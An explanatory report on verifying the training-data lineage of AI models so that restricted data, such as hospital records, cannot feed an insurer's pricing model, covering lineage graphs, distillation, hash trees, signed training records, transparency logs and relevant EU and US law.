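# Verifying the training data lineage of AI models to keep use domains separate

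## What a lineage audit has to establish

The lineage of an AI model is all the data and earlier models that went into it, and the steps that combined them. Lineage matters wherever a rule bars data or models from one field of activity, or use domain, from feeding systems in another. Such a rule is called a domain restriction. For example, a hospital may let a software firm train a diagnostic model on patient records on condition that neither the records nor the model is ever used in setting insurance premiums. The two use domains here are patient care and insurance. Some domain restrictions come from statutes and others from contracts.

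To check such a rule, an auditor has to test a developer's claim about a model's lineage. The developer can hand over the model's weights, a large file of numbers that training has adjusted little by little. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of research on data provenance, that the weights do not by default link back to the training data. An auditor therefore cannot read the model's lineage from the file. The evidence has to come from records, repeating some of the training, special hardware, cryptography or tests on the finished model, and each of these supports some claims about lineage much better than others.

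### How a model acquires ancestors

A language model's weights start as random numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that it better predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during this process. Later training stages start from a checkpoint, and many developers use one that someone else has published.

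Few developers document all of this. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for a whole family of models with *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The team pretrained the base model with 32 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens. They then continued training in two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, on material richer in mathematics and code, and averaged the two resulting sets of weights. After a further stage on long documents, they averaged the weights of the last three checkpoints.

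Averaging weights in this way is called merging, and it gives a model several parents. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that people can merge models on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and that roughly 30% of the models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, were direct products of merging.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, this dataset had about 2.25 million examples, and two models from other companies, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote much of the worked reasoning in them. Training on another model's outputs is called distillation; the model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. Olmo 3 then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, the better ones from Qwen3 32B and the worse ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B.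 The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training shifts the weights towards answers that score well. Simple programs scored the mathematics. Qwen3 32B scored open-ended conversation, so at this stage it influenced the weights only through scores. GPT-4.1 wrote test cases for filtering the code examples, which brings the number of outside models that contributed to Olmo 3 to at least five.

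Developers commonly use one model to train another. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes many current uses of synthetic data as pipelines inspired by distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts for fields such as mathematics and coding, then using them as teachers to train a single model. If a company added a medical expert, the finished model would have an ancestor trained on medical data, even though the final training run included no medical records.

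Experiments on "subliminal learning" suggest that a teacher model should count as an ancestor of its student, even though none of its weights pass to the student. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained teachers to favour a particular animal, had them write sequences of numbers, filtered the sequences, and trained students on them. They then compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student started as copies of the same model, 97% of the students named the animal with higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different architectures, the share fell to 14% and the median gain to 2.5 points, which was still far more than chance would produce.

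These experiments used small models and toy preferences. Nature Asia notes the same limit in the *Nature* paper by Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2026) that established the effect, since favourite animals and trees are simplistic traits. None of these experiments transmitted a patient's details through a string of numbers. But an auditor who finds nothing medical in a teacher's outputs has not shown that nothing passed to the student, so it is safer to treat every teacher as an ancestor.

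### The lineage as a graph

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) represents models as points and draws an arrow from one to another wherever someone made the second by fine-tuning, merging or compressing the weights of the first. The arrows form a directed acyclic graph, which means that following them never leads back to the starting point, because no checkpoint can come before itself. If a path of arrows leads from one model to another, the later model descends from the earlier one and inherits its training data.

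In a lineage graph whose arrows stand for changes to weights, with the training data as a label on the arrow, no arrow connects a teacher model to a student trained on its outputs, so an audit could miss the link. Making datasets points in the graph fixes this. Each training step then has arrows coming in from the starting checkpoint and every dataset it used, and one arrow going out to the new checkpoint. A dataset that a model wrote, labelled or scored has an arrow from that model. Descent means any path through the graph, whether through weights or data.

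The lineage graph is easy to draw when the records are good. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that repeats the later training stages of OLMo 2, gives the exact starting checkpoint for each stage (the first is step 1,907,359 of pretraining) and identifies the fine-tuning datasets by version. Most public models have no such records. Hugging Face held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and *modelDNA* (2026) describes the site's field for naming a parent model as optional, unverified and frequently absent. In a count by Horwitz and colleagues, fewer than 30% of models specified a parent.

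### A hospital, an insurer and a pricing model

Suppose a medical software firm trains a public base checkpoint, B, on hospital records, H, to produce a diagnostic model, D. An insurer deploys a pricing model, P. The rule is that nothing derived from H may be used to price insurance.

The insurer declares that P is B fine-tuned on the insurer's own claims data, C, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves each weight matrix of B unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices. Training adjusts only these thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and thin matrices 16 wide, that means adjusting 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The insurer saved a checkpoint every 100 steps of the 10,000-step run, dividing it into 100 segments.

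Here is the declared lineage beside two that would break the rule:

```
Declared:            B + C  → P

Start from D:        B + H  → D
                     D + C  → P

Let D label claims:  B + H  → D
                     D + C  → C′   (claims with D's risk scores)
                     B + C′ → P
```

In the last case, the insurer did start from B, use LoRA, and train on insurance claims, and the file C′ contains no hospital record. Yet a path runs from H through D and C′ to P.

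The insurer's assurance that it has kept the rule breaks down into five claims:

1. The file it gives the auditor is the file it declared.
2. It trained P on C.
3. It did not train P on H.
4. P does not descend from D.
5. The model that answers customers is P.

A fingerprint of the file confirms its identity in seconds. Proving training on C takes more work, but the auditor can have a copy of C and look for its traces. The two negative claims are harder to prove, and each needs its own proof because the insurer could have trained on H without using D, or used D without seeing H. Proving both still doesn't quite establish that the insurer followed the rule, since the software firm may have trained a second, undisclosed model on H. The auditor also has to check which model answers customers on the insurer's live service, because a perfect lineage for P is worth little if another model sets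 the prices.

### Hashes, hash trees and commitments

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string that a hash function computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated one. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, and no one knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. If the hash of the delivered file equals the hash the insurer declared, the files are identical, but this doesn't show how the insurer made the file. Saving the same model in another number format also changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove fraud.

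A single hash of C would force the insurer to reveal the entire dataset whenever the auditor wanted to check one claim in it. A hash tree avoids this. Take four parts of C, and pretend that their hashes have only two digits: 08, 17, 42 and 63. To join two neighbours, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add, and keep the last two digits. (A real tree feeds both neighbours through the hash function again.)

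```
              98
           /      \
         43        67
        /  \      /  \
      08    17  42    63
```

The insurer publishes only the root, 98. To prove later that the third part belongs to C, the insurer shows the auditor that part and two other numbers, 63 and 43. The auditor computes the part's hash, 42, joins it with 63 to get 67, then joins 43 with 67 to get 98. If the insurer had altered the part so that its hash became 41, the auditor would have gotten 77 instead. The proof grows very slowly with the data. For a little over a million claims, it takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

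Publishing the root is a commitment that fixes the data at a certain date without revealing it, so the insurer cannot swap in a cleaner dataset before an audit. If outsiders could guess the contents by hashing every plausible record and comparing the results, the insurer adds a long secret random number to each part before hashing it and reveals that number only at the audit. Commitments also support stronger proofs. In ZkAudit, a scheme that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) summarises, the provider commits to a dataset and model weights, then proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then ask further questions about both.

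*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a developer can tie a commitment to a dataset to the training run itself. The developer hashes every example, combines the hashes with a random number, and hashes the result to get the seed that determines the order of the training data. Changing one bit of one example changes the order completely, which makes it very difficult to invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

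A tree can also prove that a record is absent, but only if the auditor has checked that the leaves are in ascending order, as they are above. If a hospital record has the hash 50, the insurer can show that 42 and 63 are neighbours, so 50 is not in the tree. This rules out only exact copies, since one extra space in the record would change its hash. A more serious limitation is that the proof covers only the list the insurer committed to, and the insurer can truthfully commit to C and also train on H.

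### Why exclusion needs completeness

To prove inclusion, the insurer has to connect one dataset, C, to the model. A record that C was on the approved list shows only that C was eligible for training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes such records from proofs of which batches actually entered training. The model's behaviour can also provide the connection. Choi and colleagues found that a model predicts examples unusually well just after training on them, and that this advantage then fades. An auditor can therefore test 1% of the declared examples against neighbouring checkpoints to see whether each segment of training contains the data it should. They estimate that their new checks take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

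*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that an example's inclusion in the training data does not show that it influenced the model much or that its owner withheld permission. Under a domain restriction based on descent, the auditor does not have to measure influence, because any path from H breaks the rule, however small its effect on prices.

To establish that data was excluded, an audit has to account for everything the insurer used. The memorisation test can't do this because, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, auditors cannot test examples they don't know exist. Re-running a training segment from its declared data works better. When Choi and colleagues slipped in 5% of extra material from a different source, the repeated segment ended measurably far from the reported checkpoint. But the auditor has to pick the right segment. If an insurer hides a little of H in one of the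 100 segments without causing a visible jump in the weights, an auditor who re-runs five at random has a 95% chance of missing it.

A proof that H is absent therefore needs a list of what went into the model, which does not contain H, and a reason to believe that the list is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. (Cryptographers use "completeness" differently, for the guarantee that an honest developer always passes the check.) Research on lineage often assumes completeness. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that the collection under study contains every model in the tree and that each has exactly one parent. That is reasonable for sorting a known collection, but in an audit completeness is in dispute, because the audited party has a motive to omit D.

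*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) is the most direct attempt to verify a model's training record. Its system writes an entry for every training step, with fingerprints of the weights before the step, the data, and the weights after it. The closing fingerprint of each step must match the opening fingerprint of the next, so no undeclared step can fit between them. The system also re-executes a random sample of steps to catch entries that misstate the data. In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights, checking 1% of steps caught nearly all insertions of the size that earlier research had found effective for poisoning a model, and training took at most 1.19 times as long. The guarantee depends on the developer being unable to forge or tamper with a disguised program that signs the entries.

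It also requires the auditor to already hold the state from which training began. For P, such a record could establish that 10,000 steps on only the declared data led from B to P. It would expose an insurer that had started from D, but not one that had used D to label the claims, because C′ would then be the declared data and every step would pass verification. The audit therefore has to establish completeness for each ancestor, including datasets, back to points where tracing can safely stop.

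Random initial weights are one such point, and a date can be another. If a third party published the hash of B before the hospital collected the first record in H, then B cannot descend from H. The same argument clears claims data that the insurer committed to before anyone had trained a model on H. Where no such date exists, somebody must account for how the dataset was made, and even what counts as inclusion is unclear. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls membership in a training set inherently fuzzy and argues that definitions should cover provenance and preprocessing as well as the raw text. On the graph, a summary or an anonymised version of H is a new dataset with an arrow from H, and the rule applies to it unless the rule makes an exception.

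### Lineage and use

Lineage shows what a model came from, but not how people use it. The hospital can use model D to assess patients without breaking any rule, but if the insurer used the same file to price a policy, that use would break one.

Hospital data can also affect premiums even when P's lineage is clean. Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish training data, which changes a model's weights, from the input a user supplies when running the model, which does not. The insurer could paste an applicant's hospital record into P's input, or ask D for a risk score and pass that score to P along with the application. In both cases, P's lineage graph would still match what was declared. Enforcing a domain restriction therefore also requires checking which models are used to set a price, what inputs they receive, and where their outputs go.

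## Writing a domain restriction that can be checked

The hospital's rule forbids the insurer from using anything derived from H to price insurance. "Derived" can mean many things, and an auditor needs to know which ones to look for. Existing laws, orders and licences contain some wording worth borrowing and some gaps to avoid.

### Purpose limits on data

Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", as quoted by the law firm SKW Schwarz. They can reuse the data for another purpose if it is compatible with the original one. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) point out in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* that the organisation that wants to reuse the data judges this compatibility itself, and that it doesn't need to make this judgement if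 it has consent. Funta and Kohlenz note in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies rarely collect transaction histories or loyalty-card data to train models, but frequently want to reuse them for prediction.

The GDPR also does not cover anonymous data, so purpose limitation no longer applies to H if the hospital anonymises it, or to a model whose weights count as anonymous. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite the UK Biobank, a medical research database that shared anonymised data with insurance companies. The GDPR applies again once an insurer runs a model on a named applicant, but by then the applicant may have to consent or go without insurance.

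The EU regulation on the European Health Data Space is closer to the hospital's rule. It sets up public bodies that grant permits to reuse health records. Article 53 lists the allowed purposes, among them health research, which can include training and testing AI systems. Article 54 prohibits permit holders from using the data to exclude people from insurance or change their premiums. Most of these provisions apply from 26 March 2029.

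But Article 54 covers the processing of health data and does not mention models trained on it. Article 61 forbids permit holders to share the data with third parties the permit doesn't name, but it also requires them to publish their results in anonymous form within 18 months. If the software firm trained D under such a permit and D counted as an anonymous result, an insurer that acquired D could argue that it had never held any health data. No court has yet ruled on that argument.

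Catching a prohibited use is hard even when the law is clear. Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) give the permit authorities non-binding advice in *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations*. They expect that most applications will not mention a prohibited purpose. An authority may learn of a prohibited use only after the harm, through monitoring, the public or the press. Andacheh and colleagues suggest that applicants sign a binding declaration, and they list warning signs such as pricing models that sort people by health status. These measures help an authority question an application, but not find out what happened to D.

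### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used a definition that explicitly covers models. In 2021 it alleged that Everalbum, a photo storage app, had improperly used customers' photos to train face recognition. The FTC's order required the company to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the customers' biometric data.

"In whole or in part" sets no minimum, so a single photo would be enough. How many generations of models the order covers is less clear. If Everalbum had used the model it was ordered to delete to label new photos, then trained another model on those photos, it is unclear whether the second model would count as developed "using" the original data. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) listed the order's reach over derived models among the questions the order left unanswered.

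The public evidence that companies obeyed such orders comes largely from the companies themselves. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), a law firm's review, cites Everalbum's own compliance report as proof that the order led to the destruction of algorithms. A 2022 settlement over children's data collected by the Kurbo app required the deletion of any models derived from the data, but nobody had identified one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). The FTC requires the chief executive of Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition on shoppers, to certify compliance every year.

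When data is deleted years after it was shared, even an honest deletion certificate may cover only part of a model lineage. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave the face recognition company Clarifai nearly three million user photos, with no formal agreement and no limit on their use. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC in April 2026 and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. It is still unknown whether models derived from those models survive elsewhere.

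### Licences and contracts

Developers also write restrictions into licences. Meta's policy for Llama 2, for example, prohibited certain high-risk uses. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that US law gives such terms little force. A licence usually depends on copyright, and they doubt that anyone owns a copyright in model weights or in most outputs. A contract can exist without copyright, but some US courts won't enforce a term that forbids copying that copyright law allows.

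A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer posts a model's outputs online and a stranger trains on them, the stranger hasn't breached the contract. Henderson and Lemley found no developer that had sought damages or an injunction over its terms, even though people had used openly released image models to make intimate images that the licences forbade. They would rather have legislators decide which uses to ban than strengthen the licences, since developers also use these terms to hold back competitors and researchers.

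The hospital is in a stronger position than a model developer because it holds confidential records and deals directly with the software firm. But if the firm sells D to a company that passes it to the insurer, the hospital has no contract with the insurer. To keep control, the hospital would have to require the firm to impose the same restriction and audit right on everyone who receives D.

### Purpose limitation for models

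Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want a statute that attaches the purpose to the model itself. In their example, a clinic trains a model to detect psychiatric illness from patients' voices, and an insurer then runs it on callers to its telephone line. heise online's *AI models*, an interview with the two researchers, mentions a similar product already on the market, software that its maker claims can recognise depressed job applicants by their voices.

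*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* proposes two definitions of purpose limitation. Under the first, people may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. Under the second, a developer may train on a dataset only if it can prove the purpose for which the data was originally collected, and only if the model keeps to that purpose. The paper calls this duty "backward accountability". Developers would also have to assess how others might misuse a model, and register models with high-risk uses in a public database. For some models, the authority could refuse open release and require "hosted access", in which outsiders can query a model but cannot download its weights. In a talk with the same title, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2025) still described the reuse of trained models as outside the scope of both the GDPR and the EU's AI Act.

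The second definition would help an auditor because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. A developer breaks the rule if it trains on a dataset and cannot show where the data came from, whereas a missing record would normally leave the auditor unable to reach a conclusion.

The definitions don't cover every route from H to P. An insurer that fine-tunes D for pricing violates the first definition. An insurer that uses D to label its claims also violates it when it runs D. But P then comes from B and C′, a file the insurer made for pricing, so P arguably satisfies both definitions and could stay in service.

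Others object to purpose limitation altogether. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, quote scholars who think that data is most valuable when reused for unplanned purposes, and that the principle "will have to be abandoned". One example of useful reuse is predicting a speaker's health from recordings made by voice-operated devices. Biega and Finck answer that many systems could work with much less data than they collect, which addresses the objection about quantity better than the one about purpose. They also concede practical problems, such as the difficulty of turning legal terms into measurements and the lack of an efficient way to remove personal data from a trained model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that limiting reuse would help research, because patients volunteer their data more willingly when they trust that it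 will stay within research.

The second definition is harder to apply to base models. B was trained on web pages that people wrote for many different reasons, and no developer could prove the purpose of each page, so the definition, read literally, would rule out nearly every public base model. The hospital can avoid this by naming the sources and uses it forbids instead of requiring all purposes to match.

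### What disclosure laws yield

California's AB 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the summary's 12 topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any personal information, the collection dates and whether the developer used synthetic data. The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" from developers of general-purpose models.

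Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the early training data disclosures broad and vague. OpenAI's disclosure lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human-labelled data, and user data. It groups data across the company's systems, as Popular AI notes, so a reader can't tell which source went into which model.

Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging even this disclosure requirement in court, arguing that AB 2013 compels speech and forces it to reveal trade secrets. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal of that refusal on 18 November. According to Popular AI, the court had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remains in force.

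The AI Act places separate duties on high-risk systems, which include AI that prices life or health insurance for individuals. These duties would apply to P if it priced such policies in the EU. Its developer would then have to document the origin of its training data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. An amending regulation, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates to 24 July 2026, postponed these duties. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems such as P and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticised the draft Act because it required developers to disclose the original purpose but not to show that the new purpose was compatible with it. The data-governance article in the final Act has the same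 limitation.

A summary cannot settle whether P descends from H. The insurer could truthfully write that it trained P on its own claims records whether P has the declared lineage or started from D. If D labelled the claims, the insurer need only add that it used synthetic data. None of California's 12 topics covers which earlier model the developer started from, and P might not need a Californian summary at all if the insurer used it only internally. A summary also contains no hashes to match against files and no evidence that it is complete. It does give the auditor a dated public statement that later evidence might contradict.

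### Turning the hospital's rule into a test

The rule should define the restricted data by where it came from. Patients' diagnoses probably appear in the insurer's own claims file, because customers send in medical bills, so C would break a rule restricting "patient health information" even if nobody had touched H. The hospital can commit to the exact contents of H on a stated date, and the rule can cover those records and anything made from them, including anonymised copies and summaries. A bill that a customer sent to the insurer is then outside H, even if it describes the same illness.

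**How many generations.** The insurer could easily evade a one-generation limit by training an intermediate model and deriving the next model from it. But a restriction on all descendants could cover far too many models. If someone posts D's risk assessments online and the developer of the next public base model scrapes them, that model and the thousands of models derived from it all descend from H. One solution is to count every generation but exempt public text that a base model's developer collected without seeking out D's outputs. The exemption should not apply if the insurer or its suppliers put the outputs online, because they could then use it to evade the restriction.

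**Synthetic data and borrowed components.** The experiments on subliminal learning are a reason to count everything D writes, however harmless it looks. D could also influence P by choosing which claims P trains on or by scoring P's answers. P might also read scanned forms through an image encoder that another company trained on hospital documents. South Korea faced a similar question in 2026 when it tested whether developers had trained their models from scratch. The simplest approach is to count any component with parameters fitted to data.

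A ban on even one record from H is simple to state, but checking it can take a lot of work. Suppose C has a million records and the auditor must trace each sampled record back to the customer who sent it. If 1,000 of them came from H, a random sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. With 10 such records, the auditor needs to sample about 259,000 for the same chance, and with only one, 950,000. A threshold makes sampling more practical, but it should be a number of records, not a percentage, because the insurer could meet a percentage limit by adding more claims. The hospital may still prefer to ban even one record and accept that a sample can't prove full compliance.

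The insurer must keep the exact datasets, the starting weights, the code and settings, the saved checkpoints, and logs of any other model that produced or selected training data, because the auditor will need them. These records need not take much storage. If LoRA adapts 200 matrices of the size described earlier, one checkpoint of the thin matrices has about 26 million numbers, or 52 megabytes at two bytes each. All 100 checkpoints take about 5 gigabytes. Personal data is harder to keep, because privacy law or a deletion order may require the insurer to erase it. The rule should say who may hold a sealed copy and for how long, and which hashes must be kept if nobody may hold one.

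The hospital could then replace its one-sentence rule with this:

1. "H" means the records in the hospital's file with the published hash, and anything that a person or program made from them. It excludes records that the insurer received independently.
2. A model descends from H if someone trained it on H, built it from the weights or components of a model that descends from H, or trained it with data or scores from such a model. Data that such a model selected also counts. Every generation counts, and one record is enough.
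3. Clause 2 does not cover outputs that reached a public base model through general web collection, unless the insurer or its suppliers published them.
4. The insurer may not set prices with a model that descends from H, with the outputs of such a model, or with H as input.
5. The insurer keeps the listed training records until two years after it withdraws P and every model made from P. If it can't account for a training step or a dataset, P fails the audit.

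The burden of proof in Clause 5 comes from Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier. The clause depends on the auditor having a right to inspect the records, and that right must come from the contract or a regulator's powers.

### Excluding data and excluding ability

Evidence is mixed on whether a model lacks every ability whose training data its developer left out, so just testing whether P knows medicine may not be enough.

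The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that month, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro still gained 48 of the 57.5 points it would have gained without the removal. Much of hacking is programming and general problem-solving, which a model can learn from other material.

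Factual knowledge seems easier to keep out. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, filtering out text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and the filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use the dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

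In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as their test case. They trained models across a hundredfold range of sizes and compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical tokens. Removing tokens reduced medical ability just as much and damaged other abilities less. Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models. For the largest, it reduced performance on medical text as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have.

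These experiments filtered a subject out of all the pretraining data, whereas the hospital's rule excludes one set of records from one hospital. B may have been trained on medical textbooks, and C contains many prescriptions and bills. P could learn from these that a customer who buys insulin probably has diabetes, without any contact with H. A good score on a medical test therefore doesn't show that the insurer broke the rule. Nor does a poor score show that it complied, since training on a few hospital records might barely change the score. If the hospital also wants to stop the insurer from inferring diagnoses, it needs a separate clause on what P may predict, and the auditor has to test P's predictions directly.

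## Recording lineage with hashes, signatures and inventories

Clause 5 of the hospital's rule requires the insurer to keep training records, but the insurer could write those records the week before the audit. Software companies built tools that make records hard to alter or backdate, mainly to catch outsiders who tamper with a program on its way from author to user. Security engineers are now adapting these tools to AI models. Using them to audit a domain restriction is harder, because the party under suspicion also writes the records.

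### Fingerprinting the data and every change to it

To start the record, the insurer computes a hash-tree root for dataset C and stores it with a version number. Hohensinner and colleagues note that manual editing may change data sources over time and that earlier versions can become inaccessible. Each version therefore needs its own root, so that the insurer can't substitute a later version, and the auditor needs a sealed copy of the data to check against that root.

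Suppose the insurer made C by exporting data from its claims system, removing duplicates and turning each claim into text. For each step, the insurer records the hashes of the input, the script and the output. One common format for this comes from in-toto, an open framework for recording how people produce software. An in-toto statement has a subject, which is a file and its hash, and a predicate, which is the assertion about that file. The owner of a process can also publish a policy that sets the order of the steps and who may carry out each one. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) explains that a recipient can then check that only the expected parties did the work and that the steps happened in the expected order.

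With these records, the auditor can run the scripts again on the same input and compare hashes, provided the scripts do nothing random. If D had scored the claims along the way, C′ would contain risk scores that no recorded script produces, and the hashes would differ. The insurer could avoid this mismatch by entering D's scores in the claims system before the export. The auditor would then need something other than hashes to find out where the scores came from.

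### Tying a training run to its inputs

A single statement should list the training run's starting checkpoint, data, code, settings and finished weights. If these are recorded in separate documents, an insurer can attach the record of a permitted dataset to a model trained on other data or from another checkpoint.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists six kinds of claim that a developer should bind to a run: claims about the data, the code, the software environment, the settings and random seeds, the type of chip, and the run's times, logs and outputs. The list omits the starting checkpoint and any model that wrote or labelled the data, and an audit of P needs both.

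Many developers use experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases, which log each run in detail. Spoczynski and colleagues point out that these logs are typically unauthenticated, so an auditor cannot tell whether someone edited them afterwards.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades records by how hard they are to forge. At Build Level 1, the producer supplies a record of how it made the file. At Level 2, a hosted service that runs the build must generate and sign the record. At Level 3, the service must also isolate each build from the others and keep the signing key out of reach of the producer's code. Spoczynski and colleagues report that developers have begun to use SLSA for fine-tuning, but Tan and colleagues say it largely overlooks data lineage.

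If the insurer trained P on a cloud service that met Level 3 and hashed every file it loaded, the insurer's staff could not record D as B, because the hashes would differ. The auditor would still have to read the code, because a script that only copied finished weights out of a "dataset" file could also get a valid record.

### Inventories of models and datasets

A run record covers one step, but a customer may want a list of everything in the finished product, which software suppliers call a bill of materials. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover models and datasets as well as software. Tan and colleagues use CycloneDX 1.6 for claims about a finished model, such as its file format, its security scans and the permissions it needs.

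Other formats describe the data in more detail. C2PA is a standard for signed records of how people made and edited a photograph or video. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* covers credentials for training datasets and models, and has a section on fine-tuning.

Apache Sourcelume is an open-source project specifically for training data. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026), it became a top-level project in August 2026 and adds signing and a public registry to existing standards for describing datasets. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes its two kinds of record. The first gives a dataset's origin, chain of custody and licence, and the project has tried it on a public Danish training corpus. The second lists the datasets used to train a model, with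 token counts and shares, and has a field where the developer marks the disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed.

The project demonstrates the second kind of record on a model that Nierbeck and Goodyear call tiny, so it is unclear how well it would work for a large developer with thousands of sources. They state that Sourcelume does not judge whether anyone's claims are true. The disclosure field is still useful to an auditor. If the insurer leaves H out of a list and marks the list complete, it has made a false statement, which is harder to excuse than an omission.

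### Signing the output

When training ends, the insurer hashes P's files and signs the list of hashes. It computes the digital signature with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes even one character of the list, the check fails.

Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids the need for long-lived private keys, which are easy to lose or leak. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a work email address, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the account to a new key for a few minutes. The signer uses the key once and discards it. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the identity that the checker expects. Without this check, a valid signature from a stranger would pass.

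*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signature file lists the hash of every file in the model, and a single signature covers the list. The standard works with Sigstore or with a company's own keys. In June 2025 the format had no fields for training data, although the group planned to add them. A signature in that format shows that P's files are the ones the insurer signed, but does not describe their lineage.

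The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its release. A second signature at release is also useful. The coalition also suggests that model repositories could reject files missing from the signed list. This matters for P because developers often store LoRA's thin matrices in a small separate file. If the insurer's service loaded a second, unlisted file of this kind, a different model would set the prices even though every listed file still passed the check.

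### Logging the plan before training

A signature does not reliably show when someone signed, since the signer can write any date. The insurer should therefore enter its record in a transparency log, a public or shared list that its operator can add to but not change without detection. The log is a hash tree that grows with each entry. Anyone who saved an earlier root can ask the operator to prove that the current tree still contains all the earlier entries. Sigstore runs a public transparency log called Rekor.

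Before training starts, the insurer should make a first entry that commits to the root of C, the hash of B, the code and the settings. After training, it should add a second entry with the hash of P and a reference to the first. This keeps the insurer from inventing a plan later to fit an auditor's questions.

The insurer could log 50 training plans with different datasets and later show the auditor the most convenient one. To prevent this, the rule can require the insurer to number its plans and account for every one, including runs it abandoned. Even then, the insurer could log a plan to train on one dataset and then train on another.

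Intel's Atlas framework, proposed by Spoczynski and colleagues, automates most of this record-keeping. It hashes every file that enters or leaves a training pipeline, runs the pipeline in a secure enclave, and signs a record of each transformation. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a change to an old record breaks the links from all the later ones. Atlas stores the records in a log built on Rekor. To verify a model, it checks the signatures and file hashes, checks that each operation ran as expected, and then follows the chain of records back as far as the verifier's policy requires.

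Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas while fine-tuning a BERT language model and a model that ranks search results. In preliminary tests, it added less than 8% overhead to training. They left training across several linked enclaves to future work, though large models need many machines. In *atlas-cli 0.3.0*, the documentation for the command-line tool, Intel Labs warns that the code is unstable and not meant for production.

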